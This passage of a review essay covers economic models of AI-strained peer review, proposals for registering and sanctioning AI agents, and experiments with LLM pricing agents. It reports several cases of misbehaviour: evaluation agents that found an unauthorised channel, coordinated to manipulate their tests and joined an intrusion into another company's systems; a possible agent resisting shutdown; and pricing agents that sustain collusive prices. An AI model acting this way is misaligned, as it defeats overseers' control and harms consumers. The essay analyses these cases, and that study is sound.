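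The model takes the quality of papers as given. Authors who expect careless review might also put less work into their papers, which would make the spiral worse. If AI improved good papers as well as producing more weak ones, the spiral would be less severe.

Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, simulate a similar process and find a sudden collapse. In their model, review noise stays at a baseline until submissions reach reviewers' capacity, then rises in proportion to the overload. The cost of submitting is a fraction of the prize. They compare four scenarios.

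| Scenario | Cost of submitting | Reviewer capacity | Basic noise | Authors who submit | Average quality accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 53% | 0.447 |
| AI mostly used for writing | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 0.346 |
| AI mostly used to improve reviews | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.481 |
| AI used for both | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.422 |

As authors adopt writing tools, submissions at first rise slowly. At about 70% adoption, submissions can no longer settle at a lower level, and nearly everyone submits. Doubling the number of papers reviewers can handle does not then reverse the rise. Roughly halving the baseline noise in reviews does, because people with weak papers again expect rejection.

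The venue in Liu and Tan's simulation accepts 25% of whatever arrives, whereas Bergstrom and Gross fix the number of places. When the share of authors who submit rises from 53% to nearly all, the venue therefore publishes about 25% of the field's papers instead of 13%. Even with perfect reviewers, average quality would then fall from about 0.57 to 0.51 on the simulation's scale, so a good part of the decline comes from the acceptance rule. Liu and Tan also compare a change of 0.15 in cost, capacity and noise, and find that cost matters most, but this comparison is hard to interpret because noise starts at 0.06 and cannot fall by 0.15.

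The title of Liu and Tan's paper also claims more than their model can support. The simulation shows that more accurate reviewing would help, but the equations are the same whether a person or a machine makes the improvement, and Liu and Tan themselves list better matching of reviewers to papers as one way to achieve it. They dismiss submission fees as treating symptoms, but in their equations a fee raises the cost of submitting, and a fall in that cost causes the collapse.

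### The best possible editor

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) proves that cheaper research can leave science with less verified knowledge even when the editor uses the best available rule. This addresses the objection to both models that editors could do better.

His researchers range from weak to strong, and only they know which they are. Each chooses a paper's scope, or how much it attempts, which the editor can see without using reviewer time. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. A broader paper could contribute more, but it takes more work to write and more reviewer time to check. A deeper review establishes more of a paper's value but also takes more time. The editor tries to maximize verified knowledge, the total value that review establishes, with the reviewer hours available.

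If the editor could see who was strong, every hour would go where it established the most. Because quality is hidden, a weak researcher can write an ambitious paper to get the review intended for strong ones. With two types, the weak researcher refrains only if

v(strong paper's scope and review) − v(weak paper's scope and review) ≤ c(strong paper's scope) − c(weak paper's scope),

where v is the verified value the weak researcher would get from each choice and c is the cost of writing. Better technology shrinks the right-hand side, because the difference in writing costs shrinks for any given pair of scopes.

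The editor can respond by demanding more scope from strong researchers. In Achim's running example, the effort of writing a paper rises with the square of its scope. If AI cuts this effort to a quarter, the editor has to double the scope to deter the same imitation, and reviewing the longer paper at the same depth takes roughly twice as long. Alternatively, the editor can make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less review than they deserve and weak papers more. Either way, some reviewer time goes to deterring imitation instead of establishing knowledge. Achim proves that preserving any fixed advantage for the strong paper will eventually exceed any given budget of reviewer time.

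It is less obvious that the editor's best result must get worse, because the editor can change the rule in many ways. The proof compares two dates, both late enough that writing takes very little effort and the only remaining temptation is for weak researchers to imitate stronger ones. Any rule that prevents this at the later date would also have prevented it at the earlier one, when imitation took more effort. The earlier editor could therefore have used the later editor's rule and verified as much in the same hours, so the later editor cannot do better.

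Reviewers are volunteers who care how much their time contributes. They offer hours until the difficulty of sparing one more equals the average value an hour establishes, multiplied by how much they care. When that average falls, they offer fewer hours, and the knowledge lost through the editor's difficulties grows. In a simple case, where each additional hour is harder to spare than the last by a constant amount, the loss grows by a factor of 2/(2 − ε), where ε is the percentage gain in verified knowledge from 1% more reviewer time. If ε is 0.5, the reduction in reviewers' hours makes the loss a third larger.

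No editorial rule can avoid this result with the same information and tools. But the decline begins only once writing is cheap enough, and Achim does not estimate where that point lies or whether research has passed it. Verified knowledge levels off if the editor eventually treats all researchers alike, because even cheaper writing then changes nothing. The decline continues indefinitely if broad papers with lighter review are the most efficient use of reviewer time for strong researchers, because the editor then always has a reason to treat them differently.

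If the editor could observe quality, cheaper writing would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewers' hours, and it could increase both by making research worthwhile for more people.

Society could still be better off with less verified knowledge if writing and reviewing used fewer resources. Suppose the value of verified knowledge falls from 100 to 90, while the resources used in writing fall from 40 to 10 and those used in reviewing fall from 20 to 18. The surplus then rises from 40 to 62. If the savings were less than 10, the surplus would fall, and Achim's model allows either outcome. But his surplus does not count harm to people who rely on unverified papers. In medicine, for example, that harm could outweigh a large saving in writing time.

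### Polish and the value of a certificate

Ambitious papers in Achim's model have more content, but authors can also make a paper look better without adding anything to it. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models authors who divide their effort between this kind of presentation and substance, the work that determines what a paper establishes. It compares a journal with a platform that runs the same automated technical checks but does not judge significance.

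Whether the journal gets more substantive work out of authors depends on how much its reviewers reward presentation relative to substance. If the aim is substantive effort alone, the journal does better than the platform when

reviewers' weight on presentation / their weight on substance < κ/ρ.

Here κ is how hard it is to polish a paper, and ρ is how strongly polishing competes with substantive work for an author's time. When polishing was hard, reviewers who were fairly impressed by good writing did little harm, because authors could not easily produce more of it. As κ falls, the same reviewers lead authors to do less substantive work.

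Bichler and Gopal show that reviewers may rationally give polish more weight once everybody has it. Able authors produce more of both substance and polish, so among genuine papers polish still helps to predict substance. In one numerical example, when κ is 0.005, the threshold is 0.5 and reviewers' relative weight on polish is 0.28. A typical author then does 0.862 units of substantive work at the journal and 0.816 on the platform. When κ falls to 0.004, the threshold drops to 0.4, the weight on polish rises to 0.46, and the typical author does 0.754 units at the journal and 0.769 on the platform.

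These numbers show that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely. In the example, the reversal requires polish to take far less effort than substance, and the effect is small. If AI makes polishing effortless, ρ is zero and polish no longer takes time away from substance. Reviewers should also start to distrust polish once enough of the submissions are slick but empty. Still, a journal can take a simple precaution by using a review form on which reviewers describe the contribution, its importance and the evidence before making an overall recommendation. Ignoring polish makes the selection somewhat less accurate, though the loss is small when reviewers read carefully.

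The same paper also models a journal's credibility, which it defines as the share of the journal's endorsed papers that are genuine. Authors want the endorsement because readers trust it. If reviewers endorse some junk, meaning flawed or insignificant papers, more junk submissions make the endorsement less valuable and some genuine authors leave. Their departure lowers credibility further, so others may follow.

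In the numerical example, the journal could review one and a half times as many papers as the field's genuine authors produce. When junk submissions equal 10% of genuine output, 97% of genuine authors submit. At 40% junk, 73% do. At about 68%, only 29% submit, and a small further increase drives the rest away. Just before this collapse, the journal is using only about 65% of its capacity, so the cause is not that reviewers have run out of time, although authors' dislike of waiting contributes.

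Cutting the junk afterwards does not by itself bring authors back, because nobody wants to be among the first to submit to a worthless journal. But the example suggests that recovery need not be very hard. With junk back at 10%, just over 1% of genuine authors would have to return together before others found it worthwhile to follow. With junk at 40%, about 7% would have to return.

The sudden collapse depends on reviewers' mistakes. The example makes the very pessimistic assumption that they endorse junk as often as genuine work. If they never endorsed junk, extra submissions would lead to delays but could not cause the collapse. The collapse also requires the amount of junk to keep growing. In a variant where it rises from 10% towards 20% and levels off, the journal stays credible however cheap production becomes. Bichler and Gopal also warn that published quality can be a misleading measure,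 since long waits drive away the less able genuine authors first. The average genuine paper in the journal can then improve while the field produces less.

### Whether checking gets cheaper too

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, but the cost of verifying the result to fall much less, because verification depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to appear. Verification then becomes the main limit on what people gain from AI. This fits the early popularity of chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. For longer tasks, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unverified work, since the firms keep the gains and others bear much of the risk.

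The share of output that reviewers can check depends on how fast checking improves compared with how fast output grows. Suppose output doubles every year and reviewers' total hours stay the same. If the time to check an item falls by 20% a year, reviewers can check 25% more items each year, but the share they can check falls below 10% after five years. If checking time halves every year, the share does not fall. Lower production costs also do little to reduce the share if people do not produce much more as a result.

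The assumption that checking improves slowly seems reasonable where it takes years to learn whether a drug is safe, or where experts must agree on what is important. It is much less convincing for calculations, software tests and formal proofs, which can be checked mechanically and which Naito also treated as an exception. Catalini and colleagues themselves think investment could let verification keep pace. They warn against having AI verify AI, because both may miss the same errors. This is the problem of the useless second reviewer above, and how much it matters depends on how often the producer and the checker make the same mistakes.

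The models of journals also assume that checking remains laborious, but easier checking would affect them differently. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the spiral would stop if reviews stayed accurate as reviewers' workload grew, though easy submission would still bring in more papers. Achim assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but does not change reviewing. If AI also reduces the reviewer time needed for each paper, the editor can verify more with the same hours, and reviewers volunteer more hours. His theorem does not establish which effect is larger when both changes happen at once.

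Easier technical checks would help least in Bichler and Gopal's model, which already assumes that AI can check whether a paper is correct. The problem there is correct but insignificant papers. Bichler and Gopal do not claim that people judge significance better than AI does. If AI could judge it accurately and easily by criteria that a field accepted, most insignificant papers would never reach a human reviewer, and the journal could handle many more submissions.

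### Fees, quotas and better first screening

A submission fee replaces some of the cost that AI has removed. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 and submitting costs 1. An author with a 10% chance of acceptance expects a benefit of 10 and submits. A fee of 10 raises the total cost to 11, so this author does not submit, while an author with an 80% chance expects 80 and still does. The fee raises the lowest chance of acceptance that justifies submitting from 1% to 11%. In the model of Bergstrom and Gross, only the ratio of prize to cost matters, so if AI had reduced the cost of submitting from 11 to 1, the fee would exactly undo the change.

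The fee works this well because the example assumes that paying 10 is equally hard for everyone, and Naito's point about unequal wealth makes that doubtful. Suppose the author with the 80% chance has no grant, and paying the fee hurts as much as losing 90. The total cost is then 91, and the author does not submit the good paper. A rich laboratory that feels the fee as a loss of only 2 will keep submitting papers with a 10% chance. Fees therefore exclude people without institutional money as well as people with weak papers, and Bergstrom and Gross expect the effect on people without institutional money to be strong. A waiver for poorer authors would reduce the problem, but it would also give anyone with many weak papers a reason to seek one.

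Competition also keeps fees low. Bergstrom and Gross conjecture that if one journal raises its submission costs, the best authors will move to a cheaper rival, because having more competitors there does little to hurt their chances. Weaker authors will prefer the expensive journal, where fewer people compete for places. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which only 22.6% charge a submission fee, and the median fee among those that do is $143.

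The economists Lopez-Lira and Seyfi are more optimistic. According to Achim's summary of their 2026 paper, well-chosen fees can prevent the welfare losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. In Achim's own analysis, a flat fee can discourage people from submitting at all, but it doesn't stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones, because it adds the same amount to an ambitious paper as to a modest one. A fee that rises with a paper's scope deters imitation however easy writing becomes. In his two-type example, if writing is easy enough, such a fee achieves the same result as an editor who could see every researcher's quality. It would be awkward in practice, since authors could split a broad paper into several narrow ones.

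Fees also raise money that could pay reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross note that journals don't offer higher wages to attract more labour, as employers ordinarily do, and that paying reviewers enough to keep reviews accurate would break the spiral in their model. Pay could also drive away people who review out of a sense of duty. Achim considers a market in which authors buy reviewer time at its full cost. In that market, no author gains by pretending to be stronger, and cheaper research never reduces the surplus. Such a market would require contracts that reward careful review, which paying by the hour or by the report does not do.

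A quota avoids the problem of charging money by limiting how many papers each author may submit. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, studies quotas that authors cannot sell or give away. An author with ten manuscripts and two places will send the two they think are best, so the journal learns something from the choice. Lawford compares the quota with a fee that creates the same expected workload for reviewers, and derives a condition under which the papers submitted under the quota are at least as valuable on average. When authors have plenty of manuscripts and manuscript quality has an upper limit, the fee needed to match the quota's workload may be so high that some authors never submit anything.

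Quotas waste capacity in another way. Under a limit of two papers a year, someone with three excellent papers has to hold one back, while a colleague uses both places on mediocre work. The journal also learns only which of an author's papers are best, not whether they are good. Like a ban, a quota fails if people can submit under several names.

Better initial screening addresses the cause of the problem in Achim's model, which is that quality is hidden. The simplest kind is desk rejection, in which an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers. In the settings that Bergstrom and Gross tried, sensible desk rejection by a single journal made authors, readers and reviewers all better off, by an amount that depended on the editor's accuracy. Journals that share reviewers are likely to use it too little, because each gets the whole benefit of an extra review but bears only part of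 the harm from tiring out the shared reviewers.

The best target for the first screen depends on the mix of submissions. In Bichler and Gopal's example, if a journal receives 300 insignificant papers and 100 flawed ones, catching an extra 1% of the insignificant papers saves reviewers three times as much work as catching an extra 1% of the flawed ones. The ratio is higher still if screening deters insignificant submissions more easily than flawed ones. But a screen that also removes genuine papers can make a journal both faster and less credible.

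*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that every conference submission name a peer who will do reviewing work for it. Peers first rank short summaries, or gists, in sorting sessions of ten, which take about an hour. Only the highest-ranked papers get full reviews, which take about two hours each. In simulations with equal reviewing time, ranking the gists gave a hit rate of 0.81 at the cut-off, against 0.76 when peers scored them one at a time. Each submission requires an average of 1.6 sorting sessions and 0.9 full reviews from its peer, or about three and a half hours. Reviewing capacity therefore grows with the number of submissions, and each extra paper requires somebody's time instead of a fee.

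The simulations assume that reviewers can judge a paper's quality as well from its gist as from the full text. In practice, a gist can make an unsound paper look excellent, and AI can write such a gist in seconds. The proposal therefore includes an optional AI check before the sorting begins, but the simulations cannot show how well it would catch these papers. If a conference does not let AI reject anything, the full reviewers have to find the unsound papers among the finalists.

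## Arguments that institutions can be extended to AI agents

In the models of queues and screening, AI mainly adds work for institutions with limited capacity. A more hopeful view is that AI agents could do much of the institutions' own work, including finding trading partners, negotiating, and checking whether people keep their promises.

### Cheaper transactions and the size of firms

In Coase's theory, firms exist because using the market has transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could very cheaply do much of the work that creates these costs. An agent can request many quotes at once and, because its time is not scarce, start negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead.

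Agents could also make better market rules practical. For example, the deferred acceptance algorithm can match workers to employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It needs long rankings that few people would bother to write, but an agent could draft one from a short description of what a person wants.

On Coase's reasoning, agents could make firms shrink, grow or stay the same size, depending on which costs they reduce. Suppose any transaction costs 10 on the market, while the nth transaction inside a firm costs n/10 to organise. The firm then grows to 100 transactions. If agents halve the market cost, the firm shrinks to 50. If they halve the internal cost instead, it grows to 200, and if they halve both, it stays at 100.

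In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give several reasons why firms might grow. Agents inside a firm can share information almost instantly, their designers may be able to remove any tendency to shirk, and the firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. They cite a model in which falling organising costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms in many industries. Managers would then direct much of the activity that is now coordinated by market prices.

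### Bargaining over harms

Coase also argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if bargaining were cheap enough. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines AI agents constantly negotiating such deals. In one of his examples, the agent for a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street, and a delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. Ten thousand residents could also form a coalition almost instantly to bargain with a factory. Krier expects such prices to adjust within seconds, while a city council might take years to change a rule.

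Some obstacles to bargaining would remain even if communication were free. Krier considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, any of whom could demand an absurd price. He proposes a club in which owners privately state the least they would accept, and software turns their answers into a single offer. He argues that owners would do best to answer honestly, because everyone gets the same price and overstating their minimum only risks losing the deal.

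That depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose ten owners would each accept $10,000 and the developer would pay up to $200,000 in total. If all the owners must agree and receive the same amount, each is paid the highest minimum any of them states. An owner who claims to need $15,000 raises everyone's payment to $15,000, and the deal still goes through because the $150,000 total is within the developer's limit.

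The club could remove this temptation by splitting a fixed offer equally and letting owners vote yes or no, but it would then lose some good deals. If the building would cost nine owners $5,000 each and the tenth $40,000, the developer's $200,000 would more than cover the total harm of $85,000. But an equal share is only $20,000, so the tenth owner refuses. Faster negotiation does not help, because only the owners know what the building would cost them.

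Krier also suggests a recurring fee proportional to the price an owner claims. The fee would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge people heavily for being truly attached to their homes, and owners who planned to hold out would pay it only if they had to.

Krier accepts other limits. Somebody must decide whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours have a right to make noise, and this choice affects who ends up richer. A poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs cash. Courts must enforce the deals, and the state must forbid some acts outright, such as releasing a pathogen. The agents would relieve courts and councils of many small disputes but would still depend on them.

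Easier negotiation can also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues cite employers flooded with customised job applications, and expect platforms to reintroduce some friction, perhaps by charging for each post. They consider it an empirical question whether agents would leave people better off overall.

### AI as judge and auditor

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, propose using AI to help regulate AI agents. Developers now shape models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Evans and colleagues, who all work at Google, compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and norms. They argue that a courtroom works because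 "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them.

AI could then fill such roles and check other AI. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's system might review risk assessments made by the executive branch's system. People would remain involved, and no single body, human or AI, would regulate itself. The main appeal is that software could add capacity, easing the queues and weak deterrence that result from having a fixed number of human checkers.

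The courtroom example leaves out the care courts take in choosing who fills each role. Judges need qualifications and must withdraw from cases in which they have a stake, and lawyers question prospective jurors. The roles restrain each other partly because people with different interests and knowledge fill them. If copies of one model act as judge, prosecutor and defender, all three may overlook the same thing.

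In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that giving agents familiar roles does not establish the right rules for them. For scientific review, he recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording their judgments before they see each other's.

He also describes an incident in July 2026 that shows how separation can fail. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, partly to organise efforts to manipulate the evaluations. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information about the tests. An institution therefore has to enforce the separation between its agents rather than assume it. The incident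 does not show that AI auditors would collude with the systems they audit, because nobody had assigned these agents to check one another.

### What a sanction needs in order to work

A penalty changes later conduct only if the penalized party still exists, has something to lose, and cannot easily escape its record. These conditions usually hold in human institutions, but AI agents are easy to copy, replace or reconfigure.

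Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat its customers, abandon its identity and start again. In simplified form, honesty pays if

gain from cheating ≤ earnings lost while rebuilding + cost of a new identity + deposit forfeited.

Suppose an established agent earns 100 a month, while a new one earns 20 a month for its first six months. An established agent that starts again under a new identity loses 80 a month for six months, or 480. If the new identity is free and the agent can steal 500 from its customers, cheating is profitable. A deposit of 100 would make it unprofitable. But if the agent could rebuild its reputation in two months, perhaps with fake reviews, it would lose only 160, and the deposit would have to be at least 340. Large deposits also make honest business more expensive. In this model, customers entrust more money to an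 agent with a good reputation, which increases both the income it would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal.

The penalty also has to matter to whoever decides how the agent behaves afterwards. People often follow rules out of conscience or concern for their reputation, even when nobody is checking. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing agents without relying on these motives, through explicit rules, detection and sanctions that exceed the gain from breaking the rules. This makes detection more important than it is among people. Törnberg would instead hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable. An operator can have money, a reputation and a legal address, and can retrain or withdraw an agent that causes trouble.

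Records link an agent's decisions over time, but keeping all of them forever may not be best. Hadfield and Koh note that long records can lead customers to concentrate on a few agents with favourable histories, while erasing some records gives others a chance. Agents might also falsify records or, if the rules allow it, buy good ones. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses non-transferable identities, which would keep a reputation with the agent that earned it. A regulator would still have to decide whether a penalised operator may create new agents.

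### Registering agents

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes meeting many of these conditions by registering AI agents, as the law already does with corporations. Someone can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders because the company has registered an address and a representative who accepts legal papers. Under Hadfield's proposal, each AI agent would likewise have a public, durable and traceable identity. The law could hold a registered person or firm liable for whatever the agent does. Or it could let the agent own property and be sued in its own name, but the agent would then need assets or insurance to pay claims.

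Under a registration system, businesses would have to verify an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers check that a recruit may legally work. Legitimate businesses would turn unregistered agents away, so the state would not have to find every one. The state could also stop a registered agent from trading by revoking its registration. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests making businesses that fail to check jointly liable for harm the agent causes. Under its scheme, the agent's credential would ordinarily hide the owner's name from the other party, but investigators could obtain the name.

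*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues for registering agents from the start, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. Early registration would also cover more agents, since unregistered ones can multiply during a delay.

Registration would work best when an agent needs a contract, a payment or an account of its own. It would be much less useful to a magazine or court that receives AI-written work under a person's name. Under the proposal in *How to Count AIs*, human shoppers would face the same checks as today, so an agent could avoid registration by posing as its owner. Shahidi and colleagues note that capable agents can imitate human browsing. They discuss systems that prove each account belongs to a different human, for example by iris scan, but a verified person can still log in and hand the account to an agent.

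Registration also does not establish whether an agent's work is good. A registered agent could still file 10,000 weak claims, but a court could trace them all to one operator, which would strengthen deterrence.

There is little evidence on whether institutions can be extended to AI agents. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would be practical at scale. A month later, Hadfield and Koh wrote that the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents was still missing.

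### Fast and opaque agents

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human representative will work on AI. A company can give its chief executive shares so that both gain from the same results, but software does not necessarily care about money. Designers could make it care, but its interests might then conflict with its owner's. Fines and prison may not deter it either, and an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that harm often comes from incompetence, which better incentives would not cure. The OpenAI incident had a different cause, since those agents were very capable and pursued goals nobody had set.

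Monitoring is difficult because agents may act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. Kolt notes that agents can record their own activity automatically, which human representatives seldom do, but someone still has to understand the records. He calls AI monitors promising but potentially perilous. They have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and people who trust them may check even less.

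These objections apply more strongly to punishing the agent itself than to holding its operator liable, and Kolt favours liability as one principle for governing agents. But agents' behaviour is hard to foresee, and Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor control. Strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would reduce this problem but might not remove it, because even strict liability for products has exceptions for some harms that a company could not foresee. An operator who was liable for an agent but could not make it safe might insure it, limit its tasks or stop using it, so liability could reduce harm even if the agent learned nothing from the penalties.

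### Legitimacy when judgement is cheap

In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost. Courts and journals, which exist to produce judgement, therefore compete with AI. Verified information remains scarce, as does legitimacy, the social authority that leads people to accept a judgement. Lovén also thinks a community will tolerate only so much delegation to AI before it stops treating an institution's decisions as authoritative.

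A serious problem for the proposals of Evans and colleagues is that an AI auditor could issue a million findings of discrimination and change little if employers and workers did not accept them or courts did not enforce them. More computing power would not fix this. Lovén suggests measuring the problem through rates of dissent and through how many people choose a human-only process when they have the option. But people might choose a human only because they expect a quicker or more favourable decision, so a fair test would have to keep speed and accuracy equal.

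### Learning what one wants

Markets also depend on people knowing what they want, which people often learn by taking part. Kiesling (2026), in *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, gives the example of a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. The family can describe some preferences in advance, but they discover others only when they see a result that isn't what they meant. If the agent handles everything quietly, they may never notice that they could have had a warmer house for a slightly higher bill. Kiesling concludes that agents move Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge into the relationship between people and their agents.

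Delegation might also help people learn. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on work by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild argues that researchers should compare agents with real people, whose preferences are often vague, rather than with a perfect shopper. An agent can help people work out what they want, for instance by searching widely and presenting a few options. He separates this from letting the agent complete the purchase, where mistakes matter more. Delegation seems most likely to cut learning short when the agent completes the purchase, because the person may never see the alternatives.

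Agents' mistakes could also distort prices, but Hadfield and Koh explain that this would not happen if each buyer were small and the mistakes were independent and averaged zero. Suppose each agent misjudges what its user would pay by about 10%. Across 10,000 independent agents, the average error is about 0.1%. But if all the agents use a model that overrates one brand by 5%, the average error for that brand stays near 5% however many buyers there are.

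Even independent errors can lead to a poor choice when the choice depends on many traits. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's survey describes a model of AI "clones" that search for partners on people's behalf. In this model, when enough traits matter, small errors in representing each person make an unlimited search by clones worse than meeting two people face to face.

### Results that would count against these claims

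Evidence cannot settle who should start with a right to quiet, but it could count against most of the other claims.

| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap negotiation lets people settle harms privately | Let agents bargain for residents whose losses only they know | Hold-outs still block many deals that would benefit everyone |
| Roles matter more than who fills them | Change the rules and the models separately | Decisions vary more with the model than with the rules |
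| Registration makes agents accountable | Follow operators after they lose a registration | They soon return under new names or through human accounts |
| Penalties work poorly on fast, opaque agents | Vary operators' liability for similar agents | Harm falls sharply as liability rises |
| Legitimacy stays scarce when judgement is cheap | Offer human and AI decisions of equal speed and accuracy | People choose AI, and accept losing, just as readily |
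| Delegation cuts learning short | Assign people at random to shop for themselves or delegate | Both groups later know equally well what they want |

The prediction about firms is harder to test. Firms may grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more, so either outcome fits the theory unless somebody measures both costs beforehand.

The claim about roles is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Törnberg proposes placing matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing what they produce, and he describes MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, as one place to do this. A full test would also replace the models while keeping the rules fixed.

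## Experiments with AI agents under market and group feedback

Researchers can already use artificial markets and teams to test some claims about AI agents, because in these settings they know what a good outcome is and can change one rule at a time. Much of this work is about prices, because a market disciplines sellers only if those who overcharge lose customers to cheaper competitors.

### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

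Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and each earns 10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that day. The rival then cuts its own price, and from the next day both earn 5. The first seller has gained 8 once and loses 5 on every later day. If a profit tomorrow is worth δ times the same profit today, keeping the high price pays as long as

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 5δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 8/13, or about 0.62. The sellers need not communicate. Each only has to expect that one cut will lead to another.

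Software can learn to behave this way by trial and error. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both sellers charged last time. After each period, the program moves the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just made plus the discounted value of its best next option. Early on, it tries prices at random, and undercutting the other seller brings a high immediate profit. But the other program is learning too, and its best reply to a cut is often to cut its own price. The estimates for the period after a cut therefore fall, which gradually lowers the estimate for undercutting itself. When the programs stop experimenting, both may be charging a high price, with neither table showing a higher long-run profit from cutting it.

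Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that two sellers' pricing programs in a simulated market consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in that round by changing only its own price. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with lower prices for a time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the sellers had different costs or demand, and when the number of sellers changed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such outcomes autonomous algorithmic collusion if nobody designed the software to collude.

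One objection was that Q-learning is too slow for a real shop. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, considered such programs fully trained only when their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, largely answered this objection by using language models, which reached high prices quickly and on their own. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the models' instructions affected how high prices went, and concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

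### Newer tests of pricing agents

A harder test is a market where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale, so prices should fall almost to cost. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first tried conventional learning programs in such a market. One method, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings that did not include UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high here too, though not as high as when the goods differed.

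In one run, a language model competed against a simple program that raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after making none. From the third period, the model charged exactly the same price as the program. Both therefore made sales, the program kept raising its price, and by period 21 both were charging the maximum.

The information an agent receives seems to affect prices more than its pricing method does. When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's prices and replaced the full history with a summary, prices fell substantially. The share of the agents' written notes that discussed how the rival might respond also fell, from 96–99% to 3–6%. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss the main cause of high prices.

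Sustaining high prices also requires a rival that does not undercut them. One conventional program that learned from every visible price kept its price just below the language model's and earned 71% of the profits over 300 periods. The language model stopped charging a high price after about 200 periods.

Keppo and colleagues tested other differences between sellers. Their main agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and they ran each arrangement ten times for up to 1,000 periods. Two agents instructed to value future profits settled at $1.80, nearly three-quarters of the way from the competitive price of $1.47 to the monopoly price of about $1.92. The researchers repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, with five runs each.

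| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1: price against the competitive level | GPT-5-mini: price against the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees the rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both interested only in immediate profit | About 0% | −29% |
| Both patient and told not to collude | Not tested | −29% |

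Adding sellers also eventually brought prices closer to the competitive level. With three DeepSeek agents, prices were 36% above that level, but with five they were only 3% above it and never settled at a high level. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between AI agents is fragile, but their GPT-5-mini results make this less reassuring. Differences in patience or information reduced the overcharge, but it remained at 36% or more. The patient pair charged about $2.31, well above the monopoly price, so both could have earned more by charging less. The pair interested only in immediate profit charged about $1.05, although each could have earned more that day by charging more. These agents appear to have responded more to the general sense of their instructions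 than to their profits, which would mean that market feedback controlled them only weakly.

These experimental markets leave out many things that could lower prices, such as new sellers, managers who overrule the software, and customer complaints. The experiments show that agents can keep prices high without an agreement, but not how often agents used by real shops do so.

### Simulated traders

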